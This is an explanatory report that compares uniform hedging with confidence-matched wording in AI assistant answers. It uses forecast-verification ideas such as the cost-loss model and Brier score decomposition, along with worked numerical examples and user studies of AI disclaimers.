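# Uniform caution or confidence-matched wording: which AI answer style does less harm when the model's confidence is imperfect

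## The two styles and how wording leads to harm

The large language models behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers often cannot tell which answers are wrong. Wording affects how much readers trust an answer. "It is 42" invites more trust than "I think it may be 42." Developers can train a model to hedge every answer equally or to hedge more when it is less confident. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helps readers sort good answers from bad, but when that confidence is misplaced, it leads them into errors that uniform hedging might have prompted them to catch. No model's confidence is perfect, so the practical question is how imperfect it can be before uniform hedging becomes the safer choice.

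### One question in both styles

Suppose someone asks at what temperature a home freezer should run. A model that uses *uniform caution* hedges every answer equally, whatever its confidence, so it might write, "It should probably run at about −18 °C, but I may be wrong, so please check." A model that uses *confidence-matched wording* hedges less when it is more confident. The freezer question is easy, so this model would write, "It should run at −18 °C."

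Now the same person asks a harder question, how long smoked mackerel keeps in that freezer. The uniformly cautious model uses the same wording as before, saying that it's probably about two months but that this may be wrong, so please check. The confidence-matched model switches to "I think about two months, but I'm not sure." A reader who saw only these two answers could hardly tell the models apart. The difference appears across questions, because only the confidence-matched wording shows which answers the model is sure of.

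Uniform caution can be light or heavy, and it can take the form of a "probably" in every answer or a fixed notice under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes. Because the hedge never changes, readers can't use it to judge how reliable a particular answer is, which has its own drawbacks. The confidence-matched style needs at least two *wording levels*, each a class of answers phrased with the same degree of assurance, such as plain statements or "I think" answers.

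### What developers ask of their models

Two of the leading developers publicly favor matching wording to confidence. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI wants the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to express it more clearly when the uncertainty is greater. By default, the model should use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" rather than percentages.

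One of the document's examples uses MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters that a fixed procedure computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears widely on the web, so a model that has memorised it should give it without hedging, and OpenAI counts adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. For "gremlin", whose hash the model has not memorised, giving a wrong hash is a violation even if the model says "I believe" first, and a worse violation if it doesn't.

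The ranking puts the outcomes in order but doesn't show how much better each one is than the next. A developer who switches from confidence-matched wording to uniform caution turns some confident right answers into hedged right ones, which is a loss, and some confident wrong answers into hedged wrong ones, which is a gain. Whether the switch reduces harm overall depends on the size of these losses and gains and on how many answers change each way, which the ranking also doesn't show. OpenAI also asks for extra caution where a mistake could do serious damage, so the wording is supposed to depend on the stakes as well as the confidence.

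Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, asks the model to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also treats deliberately vague answers, given to dodge controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty. Taken literally, the rule about confidence prohibits uniform caution whenever the model is sure. But the rule only requires the wording to match the model's confidence, so a model can follow it even when that confidence is wrong. Anthropic also asks for uncertainty that fits the evidence, which depends on the confidence itself and can't be achieved through wording.

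Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, design guidance for people who build AI products, is closer to general caution. It recommends first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to convey that the system's recommendations might be wrong, and it bases the wording on how well the system performs. One of its sample hedges states confidence as a number ("I am 60% confident that…"), which OpenAI's default rules out. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them on their actual users.

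Developers also keep adjusting the wording after release. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the March 3 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both needless caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". In August, the company added a section to the *Model Spec* on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI describes the *Model Spec*'s preamble as an account of what the company is "trying to optimize for". All of this is evidence of what developers want, but it doesn't establish whether models behave that way.

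### From the model's confidence to the reader's loss

Wording causes harm only when a reader does something because of it, and a good deal can go wrong between reading the answer and acting on it.

The chain starts with *internal confidence*, the model's own estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Developers can estimate it from token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each fragment of text as it writes. They can also sample many answers to the same question and measure how often they agree, or ask the model separately how likely its answer is to be right. Each method can fail. A model that has absorbed a common misconception will repeat it across samples, and the agreement will look like knowledge. A right answer that can be phrased in many ways may get a low probability for each phrasing.

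Next the model has to put the estimate into words, and the risk is that its tone won't match the estimate. Training may have rewarded a brisk, assured manner, so that a model with a confidence of 0.55 in its mackerel answer writes "Two months" with no caveat. Models also add stock disclaimers to answers they have every reason to be sure of.

The reader then forms a *perceived confidence*, which is how likely the wording makes the answer seem to be right. Different readers can take the same words to mean different probabilities. A model may use "I think" when its confidence is 0.55, while one reader takes the phrase to mean 0.4 and another 0.8. Even a model that has accurate internal confidence and chooses its words honestly can therefore mislead readers.

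The reader decides whether to act on the answer or check it first, depending on how much they trust it. Even a reader who trusts the answer the right amount can choose badly if they are in a hurry or misjudge how serious a mistake would be. Acting on a wrong answer spoils the fish, while checking a right one wastes a few minutes. Both are harms, although people who worry about AI errors tend to count only the spoiled fish. A fault early in the chain may also do no harm, for instance when a model is far too sure of an answer that happens to be right.

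Under uniform caution, the model words every answer equally cautiously, regardless of its internal confidence. This keeps both the errors and the useful information in that confidence from reaching the reader.

Weather forecasters have worked with a similar chain for decades. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, distinguished three kinds of goodness: consistency, the match between forecasters' judgments and the forecasts they issue; quality, the match between forecasts and what happens; and value, the benefit to people who use the forecasts to make decisions. A forecast can have quality without value, or value without quality. A forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high in quality but of little use. It also describes a model that predicts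 isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. That forecast is poor by most standard measures, but may be very valuable to a forecaster who has to warn the public.

In Murphy's terms, Anthropic's rule about confidence concerns consistency, while harm to readers concerns value. Murphy's scheme has no separate category for how readers interpret a hedge. A probability forecast gives its user a number, but an assistant's hedge is a phrase, so the reader has to guess the number.

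### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A confidence signal can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration*, which forecasters usually call reliability, is agreement between stated or perceived confidence and the share of such answers that are right. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. *Discrimination* is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

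The *Brier score* depends on both. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the squared gap is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Take twenty answers, fourteen of them right, and three hypothetical signals.

| Signal | Confidence it gives | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
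|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.70 to all twenty | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Inflated | 0.99 to the fourteen right answers, 0.90 to the six wrong ones | No | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Graded | 0.90 to ten answers, nine of them right; 0.50 to the other ten, five of them right | Yes | 0.74 | 0.17 |

*Own calculations.*

The inflated signal separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who takes its numbers at face value will believe that the wrong answers are 90% likely to be right. Its Brier score is worse than that of the flat signal, which is perfectly calibrated but distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

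A little algebra shows why. Consider a group of answers that all get the same confidence p, when the share f of them is right. The group's Brier score is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The term (p − f)² is the penalty for miscalibration. The term f(1 − f) measures how mixed the group is between right and wrong answers, and it shrinks as better discrimination brings the group closer to all right or all wrong. For the inflated signal, f(1 − f) is zero in both groups, so its whole score comes from miscalibration, almost all of it on the six wrong answers.

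Relabelling can repair the inflated signal but not the flat one, which holds no information to recover. Anyone who knows the inflated signal's record can read 0.99 as "right" and 0.90 as "wrong". Forecasters rely on relabelling, and Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value* that forecast centres can generally use it to correct unreliable probabilities before users see them. With an assistant's wording, either the developer or the reader has to do the relabelling.

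### When a reader should check

Suppose that checking an answer costs the reader C and always reveals the truth, that acting on a wrong answer costs L, and that acting on a right one costs nothing. A reader who takes the answer to be right with probability p expects to lose (1 − p)L by acting without a check. Checking costs C for certain. Acting is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than C, which is the same as

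p > 1 − C/L.

The right-hand side is the *reader's threshold*. If a mistake is twenty times as bad as having to check, the reader should act without checking only on answers that seem more than 95% likely to be right. If a mistake is only as bad as having to check, the threshold is zero and checking is never worthwhile.

The rule comes from meteorology, where it is called the cost-loss model. Richardson traces it to Ångström in 1922. A forecast user faces an adverse event, such as ice on a road, that causes a loss L if it strikes unprotected property, and the user can buy protection at a cost C. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) state that the user should buy protection whenever the forecast probability of the event exceeds C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, a probability above 0.1 is enough. For an assistant, the adverse event is a wrong answer and the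 protection is a check. The user should then check an answer when its probability of being wrong exceeds C/L, or equivalently when its probability of being right is below 1 − C/L.

Real cost-loss ratios are often low. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A reader with the raisin grower's ratio would need to be 97% sure of an answer before using it unchecked. The ratios for chatbot questions may differ, but these figures suggest that high thresholds are not unusual.

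The model is crude. It assumes that losses can be quantified and that the user cares only about average expense over the long run, which Richardson lists among its obvious limitations. An ordinary reader's check may also fail to find the truth. Even so, the rule shows that a mistaken perception changes a reader's choice only if the threshold lies between the perceived probability and the true one.

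Suppose a reader loses C = 3 by checking an answer and L = 20 by acting on a wrong one, which gives a threshold of 0.85. If the model's firm wording makes a group of answers seem 90% likely to be right when only 80% are, this reader acts on them and loses an average of 4 per answer, when checking would have lost 3. The same wording doesn't harm a reader with a threshold of 0.60, for whom acting is the right choice anyway. If the model instead hedges so much that a group of answers seems only 60% likely to be right when 90% are, the first reader checks them and loses 3 per answer, when acting would have lost an average of 2.

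The damage in these two cases is equal, at one unit per answer, but the worst cases differ widely. Needless checking can do at most C in damage, here 3, while misplaced trust can do as much as L − C, here 17, if every answer in the group is wrong. (These figures, like the table above, are this report's own calculations.) For readers with a lot at stake, overly firm wording is potentially the more harmful fault.

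The cost-loss model also gives the Brier score a practical meaning. If many readers have the same L and their checking costs are spread evenly between zero and L, those with C/L below 1 − p check an answer with perceived confidence p, and the rest act on it. The average cost per answer is then half of L times the sum of the Brier score and the error rate (own calculation). Wording does not change the error rate, so the style with the lower Brier score, computed on perceived confidence, has the lower average cost for these readers. In the forecasters' version of this result, which Palmer and Richardson credit to a 1966 paper by Murphy, the average value of forecasts over all cost-loss ratios equals the Brier skill score, which measures improvement on a constant forecast.

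Actual readers are not spread evenly, so a single score can hide large differences in how much they benefit. Richardson looked at forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 20 mm of rain in a day. Their Brier skill score was 0.06, close to worthless, but their skill score based on the area under the ROC curve was 0.65. The event happened on only about 2% of occasions, and the forecasts were valuable mainly to users with very low cost-loss ratios. The Brier skill score averages over all users, while the ROC score stays close to the value for the user who benefits most. Richardson concludes that summary scores should be used with caution unless one knows who the users are. The same caution applies to choosing a hedging style from a single benchmark score.

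### Murphy's comparison of constant, yes/no and probability forecasts

The closest older form of the choice between the two styles is Murphy's 1977 comparison of several kinds of forecast in the cost-loss situation. Climatological forecasts always give the long-run frequency of the event. Categorical forecasts give a yes or no. Probabilistic forecasts give a probability that changes with the occasion. Murphy also included perfect forecasts as an upper limit.

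A climatological forecast corresponds to uniform caution because it gives the same message on every occasion. A probabilistic forecast corresponds to the confidence-matched style. A categorical forecast resembles an assistant that either answers flatly or declines to answer.

If the probabilities are completely reliable, Murphy found, probabilistic forecasts are worth more than climatological or categorical ones at every cost-loss ratio. There is a simple reason why they cannot do worse than a constant forecast. Reliable probabilities divide the occasions into groups and give the true frequency in each. A user can always ignore the groups and do what he or she did before, and will depart from that only where departing is cheaper. For answers, let w be the share of all answers at a wording level and f the share of those that are right. Then

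sum over levels of w × min(C, (1 − f)L) ≤ min(C, overall error rate × L).

The left side is the average loss when the reader makes the best choice at each level, and the right side is the average loss when the reader has to make the same choice for all answers.

The guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities are unreliable, because users leave the old policy expecting lower costs and may be wrong. Murphy found that climatological or categorical forecasts may then be worth more than probabilistic ones for some cost-loss ratios. The signals in the table show the same effect. A reader with C = 1 and L = 5 has a threshold of 0.80. Given the flat signal, this reader checks everything, at a cost of 1 per answer. Given the graded signal, the reader acts on the answers at 0.90 and checks those at 0.50, for an average cost of 0.75. The inflated signal puts all twenty answers above the threshold,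 so the reader checks nothing and the average cost rises to 1.50. But the same signal works perfectly for a reader with L = 20 and a threshold of 0.95, who checks only the six wrong answers, at an average cost of 0.30 (own calculations).

Murphy's paper is mostly encouraging for confidence-matched wording. In the hypothetical and real sets of unreliable forecasts it examines, probabilistic forecasts keep their advantage at most or all cost-loss ratios, even when they are moderately unreliable. Murphy continued to favor expressing uncertainty in forecasts for the rest of his career. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes his later conclusion that ignoring uncertainty generally brings "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

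Later forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather centre, show how much value a yes/no format can lose. Richardson examined forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, again five days ahead. Users with cost-loss ratios near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts from a yes/no version, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each could act at their own threshold. A yes/no forecast applies one threshold to everybody, and Richardson points out that nobody can choose a suitable one without knowing the user's costs. An assistant that serves millions of people doesn't know each user's costs either.

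Murphy's reassurance may not fully carry over to AI assistants. He examined "moderately unreliable" forecasts, and the gap between how sure an assistant sounds and how often it is right could be larger, partly because readers have to guess what "I think" means. A printed probability avoids that guess. Forecast centres also publish running scores of their performance, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about unrelated topics has no such record to consult. Uniform hedging is also less informative than a constant climatological forecast, because it doesn't give readers the long-run frequency that Murphy's user knows. They have to infer the assistant's accuracy from a phrase that never changes.

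### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 answers, and 700 are right. In the confidence-matched style, it words 600 of the 1,000 firmly and hedges the other 400.

| Wording level | Answers | Right | Share right | Perceived confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 600 | 480 | 80% | 95% |
| Hedged | 400 | 220 | 55% | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 73% on average |

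The wording carries information, since firm answers are right far more often than hedged ones. Its AUROC is 0.64, which is somewhat better than chance but far from perfect. It is also poorly calibrated, because readers trust the firm answers 15 percentage points too much and the hedged answers 15 points too little. These errors nearly cancel on average, so a developer who compared only mean perceived confidence (73%) with overall accuracy (70%) would see almost nothing wrong.

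Three readers use these answers. For each of them a check costs one unit, and they differ in what a mistake costs.

| Reader | C | L | Threshold, 1 − C/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Medium stakes | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Low stakes | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

*Averages, AUROC and thresholds: own calculations.*

Under uniform caution, the model gives the same 1,000 answers, with the same 300 errors, and puts the same hedge on all of them. The simplest assumption is that readers know the assistant's general record and take every answer as 70% likely to be right. Each reader then checks either every answer or none. In the confidence-matched style, each reader decides separately whether to check the firm answers and whether to check the hedged ones, and bases each decision on a probability that is 15 percentage points off.

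## What uniform caution prevents and what it costs

When every answer carries the same hedge, readers can infer only one probability of correctness from it, which applies to all the answers. The hedge's effect therefore depends on how high readers think that probability is, which a developer can influence but not set.

### The running example with one hedge for all

Suppose the hedge works as intended and readers believe each of the 1,000 answers is 70% likely to be right, which is the true share. The high-stakes reader has a threshold of 0.90 and the medium-stakes reader has one of 0.75, so both check every answer and each incurs a loss of 1,000. The low-stakes reader has a threshold of 0.50 and acts on every answer. Each of the 300 errors causes a loss of 2, for a total of 600.

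Now suppose the same hedge sounds more doubtful than the developer intended, and readers give each answer a 45% chance of being right. That is below all three thresholds, so all three readers check every answer and lose 1,000 each. Although the answers haven't changed, the low-stakes reader is 400 worse off.

Without any hedging, the model would state all 1,000 answers flatly. If the three readers took each answer to be 95% likely to be right, all of them would act on every answer.

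| Reader | Flat statements, perceived as 95% | Uniform caution, perceived as 70% | Uniform caution, perceived as 45% | Checking only the 300 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Medium stakes | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Low stakes | 600 | 600 | 1,000 | 300 |

*Own calculations.*

The hedge saves the high-stakes reader 2,000 units, the medium-stakes reader 200, and the low-stakes reader nothing. The last column gives the cost for a hypothetical reader who knew which answers were wrong. The 700-unit difference between that cost and 1,000 comes from checks that only confirm right answers.

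These three readers make the same choices at any perceived confidence between 50% and 75%, so misreading a 70% hedge does them no harm within that range. Outside it, their choices start to change.

Whether a heavy hedge helps a reader depends on both the cost of a check (C) and the loss from a mistake (L). By the cost-loss rule, checking everything is worth it only if C/L is below the error rate, which is 0.30 here. Suppose someone stands to lose 10 from a mistake, like the high-stakes reader, but has to pay a specialist 5 for each check. Over 1,000 answers, acting on everything costs this person 3,000, and checking everything costs 5,000. If they take the hedge to mean the answer has a 70% chance of being right, they will still act on it, but if they take it to mean 45%, they will check everything and pay 2,000 more (own calculation).

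The dividing line also moves as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, a hedge that made people check every answer would harm anyone for whom checking is more than one-twentieth as burdensome as a mistake. A disclaimer that suited an older model can therefore become a burden on most users of a better one.

### The Brier score of a constant hedge

A constant hedge puts all the answers into a single group, so the formula for a group's Brier score applies to the whole set. If a is overall accuracy and u is the confidence that readers take from the hedge, the score is

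a(1 − a) + (a − u)².

Wording can change only the second term. In the running example, the score is 0.21 when readers perceive 70% and 0.2725 when they perceive 45%. Flat statements perceived as 95% also score 0.2725, because 45% and 95% are both 25 points from the true share of 70% (own calculations).

That tie in Brier scores doesn't carry over to the table, where the three readers lose 4,800 in total with flat statements and 3,000 with the heavy hedge, because the Brier score tracks average loss only when readers' checking effort is evenly spread. For a population like that, too much trust and too little do equal harm, with an average loss of about 0.286L per answer, against 0.255L for a well-placed hedge (own calculation). The three readers aren't evenly spread. The one whose checks take the least effort relative to the harm of a mistake also has the most to lose, so too much trust does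 more damage than too little. A developer whose users mostly ask about drug doses might reasonably want a hedge that readers interpret as a probability below the model's overall accuracy, although the Brier score would penalize it.

### What a warning has to overcome

The readers in the example check an answer whenever checking is the better option. Real people seem much less inclined to doubt an answer once they have one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the language model they used got almost all of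 them wrong.

In the first four experiments, participants could ask for the AI's answer. In the last, with 853 participants, the answer appeared automatically. Participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time when its answer was displayed. An earlier experiment also measured confidence, which rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when AI was available and nothing was at stake. Across the experiments without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%.

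Financial incentives helped a little. When a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten cents, and declining cost nothing, participants who saw the AI's answer declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those who didn't see it. The group with AI was right on 14% of questions, so it lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, while the group without AI lost less than one cent (own calculation).

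Declining to answer isn't the same as checking, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked anything up. They also didn't vary the wording of the advice, or test an AI that is usually right, where following its advice would be sensible. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the cost-loss model's most convenient assumption. Merely seeing an answer seems to remove readers' doubt, so a hedge has to restore that doubt as well as lower their estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

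### Experiments with the same warning on every answer

In the cost-loss model, a constant hedge can make people accept fewer answers but can't help them choose which to accept, because right and wrong answers look equally doubtful. In practice, people also have their own knowledge, and a warning might make them read more closely, which can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Experiments can show whether a warning improves selection or only lowers acceptance if they report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

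In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) showed about 100 of their 400 participants the same disclaimer on all the advice they received. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers controlled how often the advice was good or bad, and analyzed only the cases where it disagreed with the participant's first answer.

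On the logic questions, the disclaimer helped participants distinguish right advice from wrong. Without it, they barely did so, switching to right advice 66% of the time and to wrong advice 56% of the time. With it, the rates were 71% and 44%. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.17 to 1.62, which was statistically significant, although the increase in following right advice was not significant by itself. The disclaimer also outperformed a more elaborate design that highlighted words the model had assigned low probability. That design reduced reliance on wrong advice, but apparently reduced reliance on right advice too.

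The result was different for the jar estimates. When Bo and colleagues counted only participants who moved almost all the way to the AI's estimate, the disclaimer cut the adoption of bad advice from 32% to 21%, but also cut the adoption of good advice from 47% to 39%. Only the drop for bad advice was significant, and the ratio between the two rates didn't improve significantly at any of the three cut-offs the researchers tried. This looks like a general reluctance to take advice. One plausible reason for the difference is that a careful reader can find the flaw in a logical argument, but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar by looking longer at a photograph.

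*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a blanket warning can improve selection. In the study, 419 participants saw 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained blatant ones. About half the participants saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer.

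| Type of answer | Accuracy rating without warning (1 to 5) | Accuracy rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the false answers without changing belief in the true ones, as a developer would want, but the effect was small. The share of subtle fabrications that participants rated as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%, so participants who saw the warning still missed more than two thirds of them. They also liked and shared the false answers as often as participants who didn't see it. Two thirds of the answers were false, and the researchers had asked the model to invent the falsehoods. An assistant's ordinary mistakes are harder to notice than some of these, such as a white object described as "a brilliant shade of neon green".

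Other trials found no benefit. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomized trial, 186 fourth-year medical students each diagnosed three patients from written descriptions, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for an alternative diagnosis. ChatGPT's standard warning appeared prominently in half the trial but not in the other half. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the trial measures how willing students were to change their minds but can't show whether they accepted the right advice.

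Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same warning on a misleading article that ChatGPT had written in favor of trickle-down economics. In their first experiment, which divided 603 American adults among six conditions, the warning changed neither trust in AI-generated information nor agreement with the article's claims. A 174-word explanation of why AI makes errors lowered general trust but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. The warning came after the article, so readers may already have absorbed the argument. They read no other AI text, so the experiment didn't test how the warning affects belief in correct answers.

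These studies suggest that a constant warning helps readers choose which answers to accept when they have some way to spot errors and a reason to use it. Otherwise, it makes them accept fewer answers, right or wrong, or has no effect. The wording also seems to matter. Bo and colleagues found an effect when each piece of advice came with a sentence telling people to verify it. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) gave low ratings to "AI can make mistakes", which most of them already knew, and preferred phrases such as "double-check for accuracy". These ratings reflect preferences rather than behavior, and readers may start to ignore either phrase after seeing it often enough.

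### Hedges that had nothing to do with correctness

The frequently cited hedging experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) didn't test blanket caution, although it is sometimes taken as support for it. The researchers asked 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In the two hedging groups, half of the AI answers each participant saw opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers picked the hedged answers at random, whether or not they were right, so the hedges carried no more information about accuracy than a constant hedge would. Unlike a constant hedge, though, they stood out against the unhedged answers.

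Participants who saw first-person hedges answered 73% of questions correctly, against 64% for those who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, separately for questions the AI got right and wrong.

| Type of hedge | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right: unhedged → hedged | Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong: unhedged → hedged |
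|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| General | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

The hedges lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but more so for wrong ones, because participants were free to look things up. The hedges led them to check other sources, which helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web themselves on 34% of the hedged questions and 23% of the unhedged ones.

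The net gain depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, and Kim and colleagues fixed that at half the time, which is bound to make caution look good. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a more accurate system, first-person hedges would stop improving readers' final accuracy once the system was right about 74% of the time, and general hedges at about 57%. At the running example's 70%, the first-person hedge would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point and the general hedge would lower it by nearly four (own calculations). These figures come from small differences with wide margins of error, and people might well react differently to a better system.

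First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges. The cost-loss model omits this effect because it covers only readers who keep using the assistant. A reader who leaves a good assistant for a worse source loses more than the time spent on a few checks.

### Where readers place the hedge

The calculations above depend on hedges reliably changing perceived confidence, but there is some evidence that mild hedges barely change it. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people rated 15 chatbot answers to medical questions, some worded confidently and others tentatively. Among the ten accurate answers, the confident ones averaged 5.4 out of 7 for how confident the chatbot sounded, and the tentative ones 5.3 (own calculation from the published ratings). The study is weak evidence,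 because everyone saw the same answers in the same order and the tentative answers differed from the confident ones in more than tone. If the result holds up, adding "probably" to every answer could leave readers with nearly the same impression of the chatbot's confidence as flat statements would.

Stronger general caution lowers trust, but it may not make decisions easier. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to a generic disclaimer or to one of four sets of cards describing the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health risks lowered it further. The researchers had predicted that the cards would also make people more confident about when to rely on AI, but this happened only among people who already knew more about AI. The study measured attitudes,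 so it can't show whether decisions got better or worse. But its main result is what one would expect from information about the assistant as a whole, which can lower u without indicating which answers to doubt.

### The case for uniform caution, and the reply

Uniform caution has two advantages that don't depend on any of these experiments. It needs no reliable confidence signal, so a developer can use it even when a model's internal confidence is uninformative or unknown. It also never presents a wrong answer as more reliable than other answers. In the running example, the confidence-matched model words 120 wrong answers firmly, and a trusting reader is least likely to catch these errors. The uniformly cautious model makes the same errors but words them all cautiously.

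If a reader checks everything, uniform caution also protects them when the model's accuracy drops. The high-stakes reader's loss is 1,000 whether the model is right 70% of the time or, on some unfamiliar topic, only 40%. A reader who relied on firm wording would be exposed to any drop in the accuracy of the firm answers, and might not notice for a long time. This protection is a real benefit even if one thinks it dishonest to hedge an answer the model is sure of, and it is largest where mistakes are worst.

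The benefit of uniform caution goes only to people who check the answers. Kim and colleagues found that participants without AI did their own web search on 93% of questions, while those who saw first-person hedges did so on only 27%. Many also said they had relied on the sources that the AI linked to, but participants with AI clicked a link on only about a third of questions. Suppose the high-stakes reader has time to check only 400 of 1,000 answers. Under uniform caution, the wording doesn't help the reader choose which ones, so 400 random checks catch about 120 of the 300 errors and leave 180. Checking the 400 answers that the confidence-matched model hedges catches 180 errors and leaves 120 (own calculation). A mediocre confidence signal is therefore quite useful to readers who can check only some answers, though it adds little for those who would check them all.

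A constant hedge also doesn't stop readers from treating some wrong answers as safe. Even with a warning on every answer, participants in Nahar and colleagues' study rated subtle fabrications above the midpoint of the scale, and well above blatant ones. When the wording doesn't help readers tell answers apart, they judge by how plausible an answer looks, and the most dangerous errors look plausible. A confidence signal could do better if it flagged errors that readers can't see, and worse if it expressed high confidence in those same errors.

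## How good the confidence signal must be for matching to win

The Brier score puts the benefits and harms of confidence-matched wording on one scale, which gives a break-even point for readers on average. Some readers can end up worse off even when the average improves, so protecting all of them requires a stricter condition.

### The break-even point on average

Under uniform caution the Brier score is a(1 − a) + (a − u)², where a is overall accuracy and u is the confidence readers take from the hedge. Under matching, each wording level forms its own group of answers. Let w be the share of all answers at a level, f the share of those that are right, and p their perceived confidence. Adding up the groups gives

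sum of w(p − f)² + sum of w × f(1 − f).

The second sum equals a(1 − a) minus the sum of w(f − a)². The score for matching is therefore

a(1 − a) + M − R,

where M = sum of w(p − f)² and R = sum of w(f − a)².

M is the penalty for miscalibration. Forecasters call R the resolution: it measures how far the accuracy of each wording level departs from overall accuracy, so it is zero when firm and hedged answers are right equally often. The term a(1 − a) is the same for both styles and cancels. Matching has the lower score when

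M < R + (a − u)².

In words, the misreading that matching causes must be smaller than the information it conveys plus the uniform hedge's own error.

In the running example, perceived confidence is 15 points off at both levels (95% against a true 80% for firm answers, 40% against a true 55% for hedged ones), so M is 0.15² = 0.0225. R is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015.

| Style | Fixed term | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
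|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-matched | 0.21 | 0.0225 | 0.015 | 0.2175 |
| Uniform caution, perceived as 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uniform caution, perceived as 45% | 0.21 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2725 |

*Own calculations.*

The matched wording carries real information, but it exaggerates so much that a uniform hedge does better if readers interpret it correctly. Matching still beats a uniform hedge that readers take to mean 45%. It wins whenever u is more than about 9 points from the true 70%, which means readers take the uniform hedge to mean less than 61% or more than 79% (own calculation). Readers could easily take a mild "probably" that hardly lowers their confidence to mean more than 79%.

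### Half a point of accuracy for each point of confidence

The condition becomes simpler when perceived confidence is right on average and readers also read the uniform hedge correctly, so that mean p and u both equal a. M is then the variance of p, minus twice the covariance of p and f, plus the variance of f. R is just the variance of f. The condition M < R reduces to

covariance of p and f ÷ variance of p > 1/2.

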